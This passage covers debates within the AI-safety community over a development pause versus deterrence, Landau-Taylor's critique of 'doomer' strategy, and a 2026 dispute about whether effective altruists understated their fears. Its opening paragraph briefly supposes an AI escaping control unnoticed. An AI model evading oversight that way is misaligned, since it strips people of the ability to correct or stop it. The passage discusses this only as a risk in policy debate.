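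Deterrence advocates' objection to a pause is strongest against a voluntary one, like that proposed in the 2023 letter. It is weaker against MIRI's later draft treaty, which relies on inspections and, as a last resort, on threats similar to those used in deterrence. An advantage of deterrence is that it needs no signed agreement. But rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for domination, and companies could keep building stronger models as long as no government felt threatened enough to act. Deterrence therefore does little about an AI that escapes control before anyone sees it as a weapon.

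### The charge that the strategy had failed

In the essay "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers" (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, who had long moved in circles close to the rationalists, argued that the community had made its own problem worse. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy later funded OpenAI. Landau-Taylor thought the community now agreed on only one policy, slowing AI down to "buy time". He saw no good argument for when AGI would arrive, and warned that if activists persuaded the American government that AI was the key to humanity's future, the government would develop AI for the military instead of stopping it.

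His history is mainly evidence against the older plan of helping careful people build AGI first. It is much weaker evidence against restraint, which is partly a reaction to that plan's results. But both approaches involve telling powerful people that AI will be enormously powerful, and listeners may remember that part and forget the warning. A LessWrong reader admitted to keeping quiet about AI in public partly for this reason.

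Readers also objected that Landau-Taylor had misunderstood what the extra time was for. Most people they knew wanted it for alignment research, which builds on itself whether or not governments improve. One commenter accepted this but doubted that even a hundred years of research would be enough. This commenter had come to put more hope in making people more intelligent, the one "doomer" proposal Landau-Taylor liked. Another pointed out that most AI policy organisations wanted openness from the companies, more safety research and preparations for international agreements, rather than a pause. These could be useful even if AI wasn't delayed.

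His doubts about timing don't justify doing nothing. One reader compared AI to an asteroid, arguing that it makes sense to build defences without knowing that one will hit the Earth next year. The uncertainty is a stronger argument against an immediate halt, because the drawbacks would begin at once while the danger may be decades away.

The warning about the military was harder to answer. One commenter argued that government attention could still help, because the world spent about $200 billion on AI capabilities and only $0.1 billion on safety, so only safety spending could grow a hundredfold. But the leaders who met in 2026 broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people, not money. A government can't quickly multiply the number of good alignment researchers by a hundred, and it can buy chips much faster than it can add researchers.

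### Did effective altruists hold back?

In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists on X of being too strategic about what they said. He thought Amodei and a group around Open Philanthropy had played down their fears to avoid looking alarmist, hoping to have influence when it mattered. He also accused them of a double standard, because they assumed that alignment was manageable until somebody proved otherwise, but that governments couldn't cooperate until somebody proved they could. He suggested that ordinary scientists would have blurted out their worries, and that the public would have reacted sensibly by wanting a ban.

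Alexander replied that, apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, he hadn't seen effective altruists lie much or even be particularly shy. Holden Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Alexander argued that they didn't believe every plan except a pause was hopeless, which was why they hadn't said so. He blamed MIRI for helping to start the race through its early publicity and feared that activists would use any support he gave them to attack other people working on safety.

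Buck Shlegeris, who knew many of the people concerned, thought both of them were badly wrong. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI staff had never pressed him to play down his concerns and had been more open than many other effective altruists, some of whom did equivocate. He believed that Amodei sincerely put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, an estimate Shlegeris considered indefensible. The 25% figure would then mostly cover other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship. If Shlegeris is right, Amodei had little fear of losing control of AI, so he wasn't hiding one.

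Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he intended and for conflating a few leaders' current opinions with older habits across the movement. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. Habryka still defended much of Bensinger's complaint. He added to his earlier criticism of Open Philanthropy, claiming that it had stopped funding almost all direct advocates, largely to punish them for speaking too plainly. Shlegeris rejected this description, though he thought Open Philanthropy had been wrong to stop funding Habryka's organisation.

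The public record supports Alexander on Karnofsky, who plainly said what Bensinger thought people like him were hiding. It doesn't show what less prominent people kept to themselves. One participant claimed that a former Open Philanthropy researcher had once encouraged this kind of discretion. Another had a chatbot search her writings and found no clear example. The first participant still remembered it, but was only about 75% confident that it was written down anywhere he could find it.

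Dated private documents would be better evidence, especially if they showed people recommending a pause to colleagues while avoiding the subject in public. The funder's records could show whether it rejected outspoken applicants whose work was as good as that of the people it supported. An anonymous survey could ask people whether they favoured a pause, when they first did and whether they had said so under their own names. It would support Bensinger if many respondents had silently favoured a pause for years, but if many had come round only recently, it would suggest that the community had mostly changed its mind.
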